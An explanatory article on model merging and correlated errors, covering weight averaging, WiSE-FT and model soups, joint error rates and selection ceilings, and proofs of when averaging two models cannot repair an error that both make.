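# Errors that both source models make: what model merging can and cannot repair

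## What is model merging, and why is it used for robustness?

Model merging turns two or more trained neural networks into one by combining their parameters, most simply by averaging them. It needs no further training, and the merged network takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea to 2018, when researchers averaged copies of a network saved during a single training run, and describes merging as now a mainstream part of building language models. Developers merge models to combine skills that they trained separately. They also do it for robustness, meaning accuracy on inputs that differ from the training data or that the training data barely covered.

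### Parameters, checkpoints and the merging formula

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Their count ranges from a few hundred thousand in a small image classifier to hundreds of billions in a large language model. We write the full list of parameters as θ and the network's output on an input x as f(x, θ). A classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin between two classes on an input is the logit of the first minus the logit of the second.

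Training adjusts the parameters step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. Developers usually train in two stages. Pre-training uses a very large, general collection of data. Fine-tuning then starts from the pre-trained parameters and continues on a smaller collection chosen for a particular job. Along the way, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints.

Some pre-trained models can be used without fine-tuning. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, learned from pairs of images and captions on the web. To classify an image, it compares the image with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the best match. Researchers call this zero-shot use because CLIP has not trained on labelled examples for the task.

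Now take two models with the same architecture, so that their parameters pair up one to one. Call their parameter lists θ0 and θ1. The merged model has the parameters

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If a certain weight is 0.2 in the first model and 0.6 in the second, then α = 0.5 makes it 0.4 in the merged model. The models that go into a merge are its source models. Papers that move α from one end of the line to the other also call them endpoints.

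The older way to combine two models is an output ensemble, which runs each of them on the input and averages what comes out:

(1 − α)f(x, θ0) + αf(x, θ1).

An ensemble of ten models needs ten runs for every input and memory for ten sets of parameters, while a merge of ten models needs only one run and memory for one set.

The two formulas agree exactly when fine-tuning changes only the last layer of a classifier. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers g(x), and the last layer multiplies that list by a matrix W to get the logits. Averaging the two models' logits, g(x)ᵀW0 and g(x)ᵀW1, gives the same answer as averaging W0 and W1 first and then multiplying. When fine-tuning changes every layer, the two results generally differ, because each layer works on the results of the layers before it. So a result proved about output ensembles may not hold for a merged network.

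### Why averaging works for related models

The average of two good networks is not necessarily a good network. For example, a network with two hidden units (intermediate values between input and output) can output whatever number it receives. The first unit passes on positive inputs, the second passes on the size of negative inputs, and the output layer subtracts the second from the first. Swapping the two units along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes, but it changes both the input weights and the output weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). Averaging the two versions makes all these weights zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

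Real networks have this problem on a huge scale. A layer with n hidden units has n! equivalent orderings, and two networks trained separately almost never end up with the same one. Song and Zheng write that averaging the two networks therefore combines features that do not correspond.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how much training two networks must share to be linearly mode connected. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end on the same data in a different random order. Then they measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two networks' final weights. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the mean error of its two ends, and two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier is about zero (in practice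 they allowed up to 2%).

When the copies were trained separately from the very beginning, error along the line between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. This barrier disappeared when the copies shared the early part of training. Sharing about 3% of training was enough for ResNet-20, a small classifier for ten kinds of object. The larger ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, required about 20%.

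Fine-tuning gives two models much more shared history than that. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned two models from the same pre-trained weights and generally found no barrier between them. Two models that they trained from scratch had a clear barrier, even with identical random starting values. The fine-tuned models' parameters were also much closer together, with a distance of 193 on one set of photographs, compared with 815 for the pair trained from scratch. Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found the same pattern in language models. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, and text quality stayed steady along the whole line between them. When they interpolated between two separately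 pre-trained models of identical architecture, the models in between failed at basic language tasks.

Distance matters for a reason that a short inequality makes plain. Let ℓ be the loss, the measure of error that training drives down, and let K be a limit on how sharply the loss curves. Then

ℓ(½θ0 + ½θ1) − ½[ℓ(θ0) + ℓ(θ1)] ≤ (K/8)‖θ0 − θ1‖².

Song and Zheng use this bound to explain why a common starting point is so important. It keeps the distance on the right-hand side of the inequality small, so the average cannot be much worse than its source models. The bound does not establish whether the average will be any better.

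However, Neyshabur and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned from the same weights make more similar mistakes than models trained from scratch. The shared starting weights that make two models safe to average also make them more likely to be wrong on the same inputs.

### Three common ways to merge

The simplest merge interpolates between the weights of a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned version. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) named this WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning) in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*.

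A model soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one pre-trained model. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP 72 times on ImageNet with different settings. Their greedy soup starts with the most accurate model and tries adding the others in order, keeping each one only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall. It reached 81.03% on ImageNet, against 80.38% for the best single model, and 50.75% against 47.83% on altered versions of the test. An output ensemble did about as well (81.19% and 50.77%), but it has to run every member model on each input.

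*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines a task vector as the fine-tuned parameters minus the pre-trained ones, τ = θ1 − θ0. Adding ατ to the pre-trained model gives the merging formula again, but task vectors can also be subtracted or combined with each other. Adding the vectors for two image tasks produced one model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two models fine-tuned separately. Subtracting a vector obtained by fine-tuning on toxic comments cut the share of GPT-2's output that was toxic from 4.8% to 0.8%.

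### The result that made merging a robustness tool

WiSE-FT addressed a known weakness of fine-tuning. A fine-tuned CLIP does much better on the kind of photograph it has trained on, and often worse on everything else. Wortsman and colleagues measured this with five variants of the ImageNet test: a fresh collection of similar photographs (V2), paintings and other renditions (R), sketches, objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet), and photographs that an earlier network had misclassified (A). These are the accuracies, in percent, for the CLIP model known as ViT-B/16:

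| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Merged, α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | 53.9 |
| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 49.6 | 57.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 36.7 | 52.2 |
| Average of the five variants | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 |

Fine-tuning gained 13 points on ImageNet and lost about 4 on the variants. The halfway model beat both of its sources on all six tests, although one would expect it to score between them. α had not been tuned for this result, and the best α raises the average on the variants only to 63.5%. The effect is common but not guaranteed. For BASIC-L, a stronger model of the same type, the halfway merge averaged 83.4% on the variants, slightly below the zero-shot model's 84.1%.

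Part of the explanation is the margin, the gap between a model's top two logits. Wortsman and colleagues studied margins in the version of WiSE-FT that fine-tunes only the last layer, where merging and ensembling are equivalent. The zero-shot model had the larger margin on most of the ImageNet variants, while the fine-tuned model had the larger margin on ImageNet itself. A larger margin has more influence on an average, so when the two models disagreed, the average tended to favor the prediction of the model better suited to the images.

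### Merging in 2025 and 2026

Those experiments are from 2021 and 2022, and developers have since begun using merging to produce large models. *WSM* (2025), a paper on training schedules, distinguishes two main uses: combining separately trained models, and averaging checkpoints from a single training run. Cohere's report *Command A* (2025) describes an example of the first, in which Cohere used merging to give one language model expert-level abilities in different areas. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a smaller example. Its developers trained three runs from the same base checkpoint, and the uniform average of the three resulting models scored higher than each of them on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

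The second use is partly a way to save effort. Developers normally reduce the training step size towards the end of pre-training, and *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that averaging checkpoints trained at a constant step size can match the result. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter language model whose released base version is an average of its last six checkpoints, with more weight on the later ones. SK Telecom says it averaged them to improve robustness and generalization. But those checkpoints are only about 1.6 billion tokens (word fragments) apart in a pre-training run of about 8.2 trillion, so they are nearly the same model and probably share most of their errors.

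Not every team finds the gains from merging worthwhile. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports 22 trial merges of late checkpoints, with small improvements in German and a trade-off. The team kept a single checkpoint instead. *PAN 2* (2026) describes a model that simulates how scenes develop. The released version is a merge of 70% one checkpoint and 30% a later one. Human reviewers ranked it above two other merges, but the margins were too small to show that it was better.

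### Rare classes, new domains and shared failures

Robustness covers two separate problems, rare classes and changes of domain. A rare class, or tail class, has few training examples. If a collection of wildlife photographs contains thousands of deer and a dozen lynxes, lynx is a rare class. Examples can also be scarce within a class that is otherwise well covered, and Ilharco and colleagues mention lions indoors. A change of domain means the inputs come from a different source than the training data, which can introduce new kinds of picture or break a link between picture and label that held in the training data. Moving the wildlife classifier to cameras in another region is a change of domain, even if the animals are the same.

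WiSE-FT helped in a case much like this one. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, the zero-shot model had a macro F1 of 15.5, the fine-tuned model 39.9 and the halfway merge 46.1. Macro F1 gives every species equal weight, however few pictures it has, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the improvement came from common species, rare ones or both.

These averages also don't separate the images that one source model already had right from the images that both had wrong. On ImageNet-A, the zero-shot model was right on 49.8% of the images and the fine-tuned model on 36.7%. Both were therefore wrong on at least 13.5%, the share left if they were never right on the same image. Wortsman and colleagues were pessimistic about such cases: "If two models make coincident mistakes, so will their ensemble." Merging's benefit is easy to understand where one model is right, but its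 effect is less clear where both are wrong.

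## When do two models make the same error?

When both source models are wrong, it matters how they are wrong, and "the same error" can mean three different things.

Suppose two image classifiers label a photograph of bees on a hummingbird feeder, and the correct label is "bee". If both give a wrong label, they make a joint error, even if their labels differ. If both give the label "hummingbird", they also make a same-answer error. They make a same-cause error if both are wrong because they rely on the same misleading feature, here the feeder, or lack the same information.

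In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found photographs like this on the web, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". The error comes from ImageNet's training data, where about 15% of the hummingbird photographs show a feeder and another 15% show part of one, while no other class contains feeders. The classifiers also answered "hummingbird" for feeders with no bird in sight, so the feeder alone was enough. The feeder is a spurious feature, one that goes with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

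In that case both models are wrong, they give the same answer, and their errors have the same cause, but joint errors don't always share an answer or a cause. Suppose the first model answers "hummingbird" because of the feeder, while the second cannot make out the blurred insects and answers "fly". This is a joint error, but the answers and causes differ. If the blur made the second model answer "hummingbird" too, the two would give the same answer for different reasons. If the second model instead responded to the feeder with "vase", the errors would share a cause but not an answer.

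What merging can repair depends on whether the two models give the same wrong answer. If they give different wrong answers for a photograph of a bee but both rank "bee" second, averaging their outputs can put it first. If both rank "hummingbird" first, averaging their outputs provably keeps it there. The cause of a shared error matters when choosing a better pair of source models, because other models trained on the same photographs may well have the same weakness.

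### The joint error rate

Three numbers determine how often two models are wrong together: their error rates p1 and p2 on the same set of inputs, and their error correlation ρ. The error correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two lists, one for each model, with a 1 for every input the model gets wrong and a 0 for every input it gets right. When ρ is zero, the models are wrong together as often as they would be if they erred independently.

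A list of this kind has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). The covariance of the two lists is the joint error rate minus p1p2. Putting these into the definition of correlation and rearranging gives

joint error rate = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

The first term is the joint error rate that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. The joint error rate can't exceed the smaller of p1 and p2, because every joint error is also an error of the better model. It also can't fall below p1 + p2 − 1 when that number is positive.

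If one model is wrong on 20% of images, another is wrong on 15%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of images. An error correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.357, or about 7.1 percentage points, for a total of about 10.1%. Out of 1,000 images, both models are then wrong on about 101 and both are right on 751. The first alone is wrong on 99, and the second alone is wrong on 49.

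Now imagine a perfect selector that picks the right source model whenever there is one. It fails only on joint errors, so its accuracy is 1 minus the joint error rate, or about 89.9% in the example. This is the selection ceiling. It varies a good deal with ρ, even though the two models' own accuracies stay at 80% and 85%:

| Error correlation ρ | Joint errors | Selection ceiling | Possible gain over the better model |
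| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0% | 97.0% | 12.0 points |
| 0.25 | 6.6% | 93.4% | 8.4 points |
| 0.5 | 10.1% | 89.9% | 4.9 points |
| 0.84 | 15.0% | 85.0% | none |

The last row shows the maximum ρ, 0.84, which occurs when the first model makes every error that the second does. It cannot reach 1 because the two models have different error rates.

A low correlation isn't enough to make two models a good pair. Replacing the 15% model with one that has an error rate of 30% and a correlation of only 0.25 with the first model raises joint errors slightly, to 10.6%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used the same formula to measure how much of the overlap in real models comes from correlation. They asked 15 open-weight language models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, whether claims were true. After they adjusted for the models' tendency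 to answer yes, pairs of models labeled the same false claim true 13.3% of the time. Independent errors accounted for 9.3 points and correlation for the other 4.0, so most of the overlap came from the models being wrong often.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the selection ceiling holds for every method that returns one of the models' own answers, whether it picks a model for each question or takes a vote. A merged model may give an answer that matches neither source's, so it could in principle score above the ceiling, but it could also score well below it.

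For WiSE-FT on ImageNet-A, the share of photographs that both source models got wrong is at least 13.5% and at most 50.2%, the zero-shot model's own error rate. The selection ceiling is therefore between 49.8% and 86.5%. The merged model's accuracy is 52.2%, so it may have repaired some joint errors, or it may only have kept part of what one source or the other already had right. Determining which happened would require an image-by-image count.

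### Separating same-answer errors from the rest

True-or-false claims have only one wrong answer, so every joint error is also a same-answer error. With more classes, both models can be wrong but give different answers, and the formula covers only joint errors. To account for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) multiplies two rates. The first is how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and the second, error agreement, is how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

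Suppose the two image models above have an error agreement of 60%. Then about 61 of their 101 joint errors per 1,000 images are same-answer errors, and on the other 40 the models give different wrong answers. Another pair could have the same ρ and the same selection ceiling with hardly any same-answer errors.

Some widely used measures don't distinguish between two models giving the same wrong answer and giving different ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out that two models that are always wrong get a perfect score on a measure called error consistency even if their wrong answers differ. Their measure, CAPA, counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of the probability that each model gives to each option.

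### Early measurements on image classifiers

Researchers measured these overlaps in image classifiers before the recent studies of language models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that the share of images two classifiers both got right or both got wrong was about 25 percentage points higher than if their errors were independent. For two classifiers with the average accuracy of 75.6%, this means both would be wrong on roughly 18% of images, compared with 6% if their errors were independent.

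Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, written κ, as a way to compare such overlaps. It takes the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

For the worked example, κ is 0.49, almost the same as ρ. Geirhos and colleagues tested standard ImageNet networks on 160 line drawings, among other pictures. The highest κ they found was 0.793, between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which have very different depths and wiring. The networks agreed with each other more than people did about which pictures were hard.

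In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) investigated why models make the same errors. They trained variants of one small network, changing one setting at a time, such as the architecture, the order of the data or the random starting values. Agreement between the variants (κ) stayed at around 0.7 whatever they changed. They then compared 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including CLIP. At least ten of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the ImageNet test images, and at least ten were wrong on another 11.5%. When they removed both groups of images, agreement between models fell sharply, in many cases to about zero.

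They concluded that the images themselves cause much of the overlap. Some of the fall in agreement comes from the method, because removing cases where models agree necessarily lowers agreement. But people could also tell which of two images the networks would get wrong for 81% of pairs, which supports the idea that some images are hard for any network of this kind. The especially similar mistakes that Neyshabur and colleagues found in fine-tuned siblings therefore add to an overlap that is already large between unrelated models.

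### How often language models share errors

The recent studies of language models compare or combine the outputs of separate models. None of them averages parameters, which would be impossible for many of the models because their architectures differ. The studies therefore show how errors overlap, but not how weight averaging affects that overlap.

The largest study of this question is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and compared every pair of models on the questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where 349 models answered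 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, pairs agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from random picks.

Even unrelated models might agree on errors more often than random guessing would predict, because good exam questions have one tempting wrong option. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. On the Hugging Face data, error agreement was 6.6 points higher for pairs with a shared developer and 7.6 points higher for pairs with a shared base architecture. On Helm, the difference for a shared developer was only 2.2 points.

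With the other factors held fixed, agreement was also about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on Helm when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. One possible reason is that the questions good models still miss are the misleading or badly written ones. If so, better source models would make fewer errors overall but share more of those that remain. Another possible reason is that more accurate models work more alike, and the regression can't separate the two explanations.

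Shared errors can limit what a majority vote corrects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options, without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

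Manrique and colleagues attribute the gap between 84.3% and 98.4% to correlated errors, and write that the collective "knows" the answer. But the 98.4% is weaker evidence than it looks, because if 15 models picked among four options at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. The vote also did better than the comparison with Gemini suggests, since the 15 models averaged only 74.6%. It corrected many of the typical model's errors, but the weaker models made it miss some questions that the best model got right.

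Chen tested how much the multiple-choice format hides shared errors on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In multiple-choice form, each of 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. Chen then gave models 79 of the questions without the options, so they could no longer pick the right answer by luck, and every model missed the same 10 (12.7%). These counts are small, and a panel of language models graded the free answers, but the size of the change suggests that multiple-choice tests underestimate joint error rates on tasks with open answers.

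Pairwise correlations also become less informative as more models join, so the formula, which is exact for a merge of two models, is only a starting point for a soup of many. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with zero correlation between every two of them. If the number of models that are wrong is always odd, all three fail together on a quarter of the questions. If it is always even, they never all fail together, even though the correlations are the same. Chen found a real gap of this kind with 67 models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Based on the average pairwise correlation, all of them should have failed on 2.1% of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2%.

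*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts the correlation between models' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39. With k voters and average correlation ρ, the effective number of votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), or about 2.2 for the nine models. Adding more models with the same average correlation would never raise it above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

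### Finding the cause

None of these counts establishes that two models' errors have the same cause. Two models may give the same wrong answer because they learned the same misconception, because the question is misleading, or because the answer key is wrong. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about images, where similar errors are necessary but not sufficient to show that two models work in the same way.

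Researchers can rule out some explanations for shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models' errors on rough numerical estimates correlate at 0.59. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them barely changed the shared error, so the answer key was not the main cause. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options to test whether models favor certain letters. Some of the shared pattern followed the letter rather than the content, but most of that part came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

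Reading the questions also helps, because shared errors can have different causes. All 15 models missed the same five Colombian questions, and Manrique and colleagues examined each one. One was about a resolution that the prompt did not include, so the models all lacked the same information. In two, the right answer was "both" or "none", but the models chose a concrete option. One was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree.

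The strongest evidence comes from changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the error changes too. Neuhaus and colleagues did this for spurious features. For example, they found the part of a network's "hummingbird" score that rose when a feeder was present and removed its positive contribution. Doing this for the spurious features they had identified made the network less likely to name a class when only the misleading feature was present, and it lost almost no accuracy on ordinary test images. The correction also worked on ImageNet classifiers with other architectures, after they had matched each feature to the new network. This is good evidence that those classifiers had learned the same misleading associations.

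## What does averaging do to an error that both models make?

If two models both score the same wrong class above the right one, averaging their outputs never repairs the error. Averaging their parameters gives almost the same result when the models are close together, so merging them usually doesn't repair it either. When the models are far apart, averaging their parameters can correct an error that both make or introduce one that neither makes.

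### The exact case: averaging outputs

Suppose that, for the photograph of bees on a hummingbird feeder, the first model gives "hummingbird" a logit of 4.0 and "bee" a logit of 3.5, while the second gives them 5.0 and 2.0. The margins of "hummingbird" over "bee" are 0.5 and 3.0. Averaging the logits equally gives 4.5 for "hummingbird" and 2.75 for "bee", a margin of 1.75.

Other values of α change the size of this margin but not its sign. If the two models' margins are m0 and m1, the output ensemble's margin is

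(1 − α)m0 + αm1.

For α between 0 and 1 this is a weighted average of two positive numbers, so it is positive. In the example it always lies between 0.5 and 3.0, so "hummingbird" stays ahead of "bee" and the ensemble cannot output "bee". Choosing a different α for each image doesn't help, because the argument applies to each image separately. The argument also holds for any number of models if the same wrong class beats the right one in all of them.

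The wrong class that both models rank above the right one doesn't have to be either model's answer. If the right class is "bee" and the models answer "fly" and "vase", but both rank "hummingbird" above "bee", the ensemble still cannot answer "bee". The proof therefore covers every case where both models give the same wrong answer, and some where they give different wrong answers. The wrong answers can cancel only if no wrong class ranks above the right one in both models.

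Averaging probabilities instead of logits leads to the same conclusion. A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the class with the higher logit always gets the higher probability. Both models therefore give "hummingbird" a higher probability than "bee", and so does any weighted average of the two. Calibration doesn't change the order either, since it usually divides a model's logits by a positive constant to make its confidence match its accuracy.

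The choice of averaging method can still matter on other inputs. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compares three methods on CREMA-D, a collection of clips of actors expressing emotions. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy for every ensemble size from two to eight, followed by averaging calibrated probabilities and then uncalibrated probabilities. All three methods fail on clips where the same wrong class scores higher than the right one in every model, so these differences must come from the other clips.

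With only two classes, there is only one wrong answer, so every joint error is a same-answer error and the proof covers it. If two models have a joint error rate of 10.1% on a yes-or-no task, as in the earlier example, no average of their outputs could score above the selection ceiling of 89.9%.

The proof also covers merges of classifiers that share frozen features and differ only in their last layer, because merging such classifiers is equivalent to ensembling them.

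Restricting α to the range from 0 to 1 is essential. At α = 1.5, which is past the second model by half the distance between the two, the margin becomes 1.5m1 − 0.5m0. This is negative if m0 is more than three times m1. So if fine-tuning has cut a wrong class's lead by more than two thirds, going further in the same direction may remove the rest of it.

Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, tried this with a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. They fine-tuned a version to ignore misleading instructions planted in the text, then multiplied the resulting change in weights by 1.5. This raised the fine-tuned version's score on such texts only from 101 to 102 out of 106, while its general accuracy fell from 1.1 points above the plain model to 1.3 points below it.

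### From averaged outputs to averaged parameters

Extending the proof to a merge of models that differ in every layer requires a bound on how far the merged model's logits can be from the ensemble's. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer et al., 2022) builds on earlier work to give such a bound for models whose weights are close together.

Let θ̄ be the average of the source models' parameters, and let δm = θm − θ̄ be the distance and direction from that average to model m. Close to θ̄, the network's output is nearly a straight-line function of its parameters:

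f(x, θm) = f(x, θ̄) + slope · δm + an error of order ‖δm‖².

Now average this equation over all the source models. The left side becomes the ensemble's output. On the right, the slope terms cancel, because the deviations from an average always add up to zero. That leaves

merged output = ensemble output + O(Δ²),

where Δ is the largest distance of any source model from the average. The symbol O(Δ²) means that, for small Δ, the gap is at most some constant times Δ². Halving the distances cuts this limit to a quarter. Unequal weights give the same result, since the weighted deviations also add up to zero.

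For two models the constant is easy to write down. If K limits how sharply a logit curves along the line between them, the merged logit differs from the ensemble's by at most

½α(1 − α)K‖θ0 − θ1‖².

At α = 0.5 this equals (K/8)‖θ0 − θ1‖², the same expression that Song and Zheng used for the loss.

A joint error survives if this gap is small compared with the margins. Suppose both source models score a wrong class at least γ above the right one. Then the ensemble does too. If merging moves each logit by less than γ/2 from the ensemble's value, the margin shrinks by less than γ, even if the wrong class's logit falls and the right one's rises, so the wrong class stays ahead. The error is certain to survive if ‖θ0 − θ1‖² is less than 4γ/K.

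In the bee example the smaller margin is 0.5, so shifts below 0.25 in each logit cannot repair the error at any α. At α = 0.5 the ensemble's margin is 1.75, so even shifts of 0.8 would not be enough. A shared error is therefore harder for a merge to repair when the wrong class has a larger lead.

This condition guarantees that the error survives merging, but errors can also survive without it. For example, if merging raises both logits by the same amount, the margin doesn't change. The condition is also hard to check, because K is usually unknown for a real network. Many networks also use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU has a kink at zero, where its curvature isn't defined. How well the approximation works in practice therefore has to be measured.

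### How close are merged models to ensembles?

In *M-Loss*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) looked at where the gap starts. Suppose a hidden unit receives 3 in one model and −1 in the other. Averaging these inputs gives 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives 3 and 0, which average to 1.5, so the gap is 0.5. When the two inputs have the same sign, there is no gap.

A gap therefore arises only at a unit whose input is near zero, where a small difference between the models can change the input's sign. Wang and colleagues assumed that the pre-trained model's input to a unit is equally likely to fall anywhere between −k and k, and that fine-tuning scatters it with a standard deviation σ much smaller than k. The average gap at that unit is then about σ²/(8k). Their own constant is nearly twice as large, but the dependence on σ and k is the same, so doubling σ makes the gap four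 times as large.

This supports the idea that merging works like ensembling for lightly fine-tuned models, but it describes one unit at a time. Later layers can magnify or cancel these gaps, so small gaps inside the network don't guarantee small changes in the final logits.

Three sets of experiments compare the finished models. Ramé and colleagues averaged 20 networks they had fine-tuned for the same task with different settings, and tested them on five collections of images from unfamiliar domains. Khan and colleagues averaged four specialist versions of their multiple-choice model, each trained for one task: coping with misleading option names, sorting requests to a personnel department, ignoring planted instructions or handling long texts. Wang and colleagues averaged eight CLIP models, each fine-tuned for a different task, such as reading traffic signs or classifying satellite images,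 and did so for both a smaller CLIP model (ViT-B/32) and a larger one (ViT-L/14).

| Source models | Accuracy of merged model | Accuracy of output ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 runs for the same job | 67.6% | 67.2% |
| 4 specialists, multiple-choice questions | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| 8 different image tasks, larger CLIP | 79.5% | 85.6% |
| 8 different image tasks, smaller CLIP | 65.9% | 78.6% |

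The approximation is good for models with similar training and poor for models with very different tasks. Even among models with similar training, the distance between them matters. When Ramé and colleagues started every run from a randomly initialized last layer, the merged model scored 48.9% on photographs from wildlife cameras, against 51.0% for the ensemble. When they trained the last layer first and started every run from the result, which keeps the models closer together, the merged model scored 51.4%, against 50.8% for the ensemble.

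The gap between the merged model and the ensemble also varies widely by task, which the averages in the last row don't show. On photographs of scenes, the smaller merged model was only 1.4 points behind the ensemble. On traffic signs it scored 52.8% and the ensemble 81.1%, so the two must have given different answers for at least 28% of the images. When they differ this much, we can conclude little about the merged model from a proof about the ensemble.

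Equal accuracy doesn't show that two models give the same answers. The merged model nearly matched the ensemble in general accuracy, but it kept on average 52% of what each specialist had gained in its own skill, while the ensemble, which averages the specialists' probabilities, kept only 28%. Khan and colleagues suggest that when only one member of an ensemble has a skill, the others easily outvote it. The merged model evidently behaved differently from the ensemble on questions testing those skills, in this case for the better.

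Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, measured how far a network's logits depart from a straight line as its parameters change. If the logits changed in a straight line from one source model to the other, merging and ensembling would agree exactly. Hidekel and Raviv fine-tuned CLIP models for six image tasks and added part of one task's vector to the model for another task. They used the cosine to compare the resulting change in the logits with the change that the slope at the starting point predicted. A cosine of 1 means the two changes have the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means they are unrelated.

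With 20% of the other task's vector, the average cosine was 0.95, although the worst pair of tasks reached only 0.30. Only about 1% of predictions changed at this strength, and the slope correctly identified 82% of those. With the whole vector, the cosine fell to 0.74. For complete merges of all six tasks, it was between 0.67 and 0.79, depending on the merging method. Using two slopes, taken a quarter and three quarters of the way along the path, raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99. So the logits follow a fairly smooth curve over a complete merge, not a straight line.

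The slope also changes quickly near the pre-trained model. When Hidekel and Raviv measured it there instead of at the fine-tuned model, the cosine was only 0.12. Most of the turn happened at the start of fine-tuning, when the slope's direction changed by 45 degrees within about 20 of the 2,000 training steps. A merge between a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned version, as in WiSE-FT, crosses this region, so the straight-line argument is probably weaker for that merge than for a merge of two fine-tuned models.

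Khan and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of their model on the same data with different random seeds, then merged them halfway. On 1,065 test questions, the copies disagreed on 8.3%, and the merged model differed from the first copy on 4.2% and from the second on 4.7%. Because the merged model must differ from at least one copy wherever the two disagree, these figures imply that it changed an answer the copies shared on at most three questions. The two copies were nearly identical models.

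These percentages correspond to 88, 45 and 50 questions. The merged model therefore differs from the two copies 95 times in total (45 + 50). At least 88 of those differences are on the 88 questions where the copies disagreed, because the merged model had to differ from at least one copy on each. That leaves at most seven differences on the 977 questions where the copies agreed. Changing an answer that both copies gave counts as two differences, so the merged model did this on at most three of those questions.

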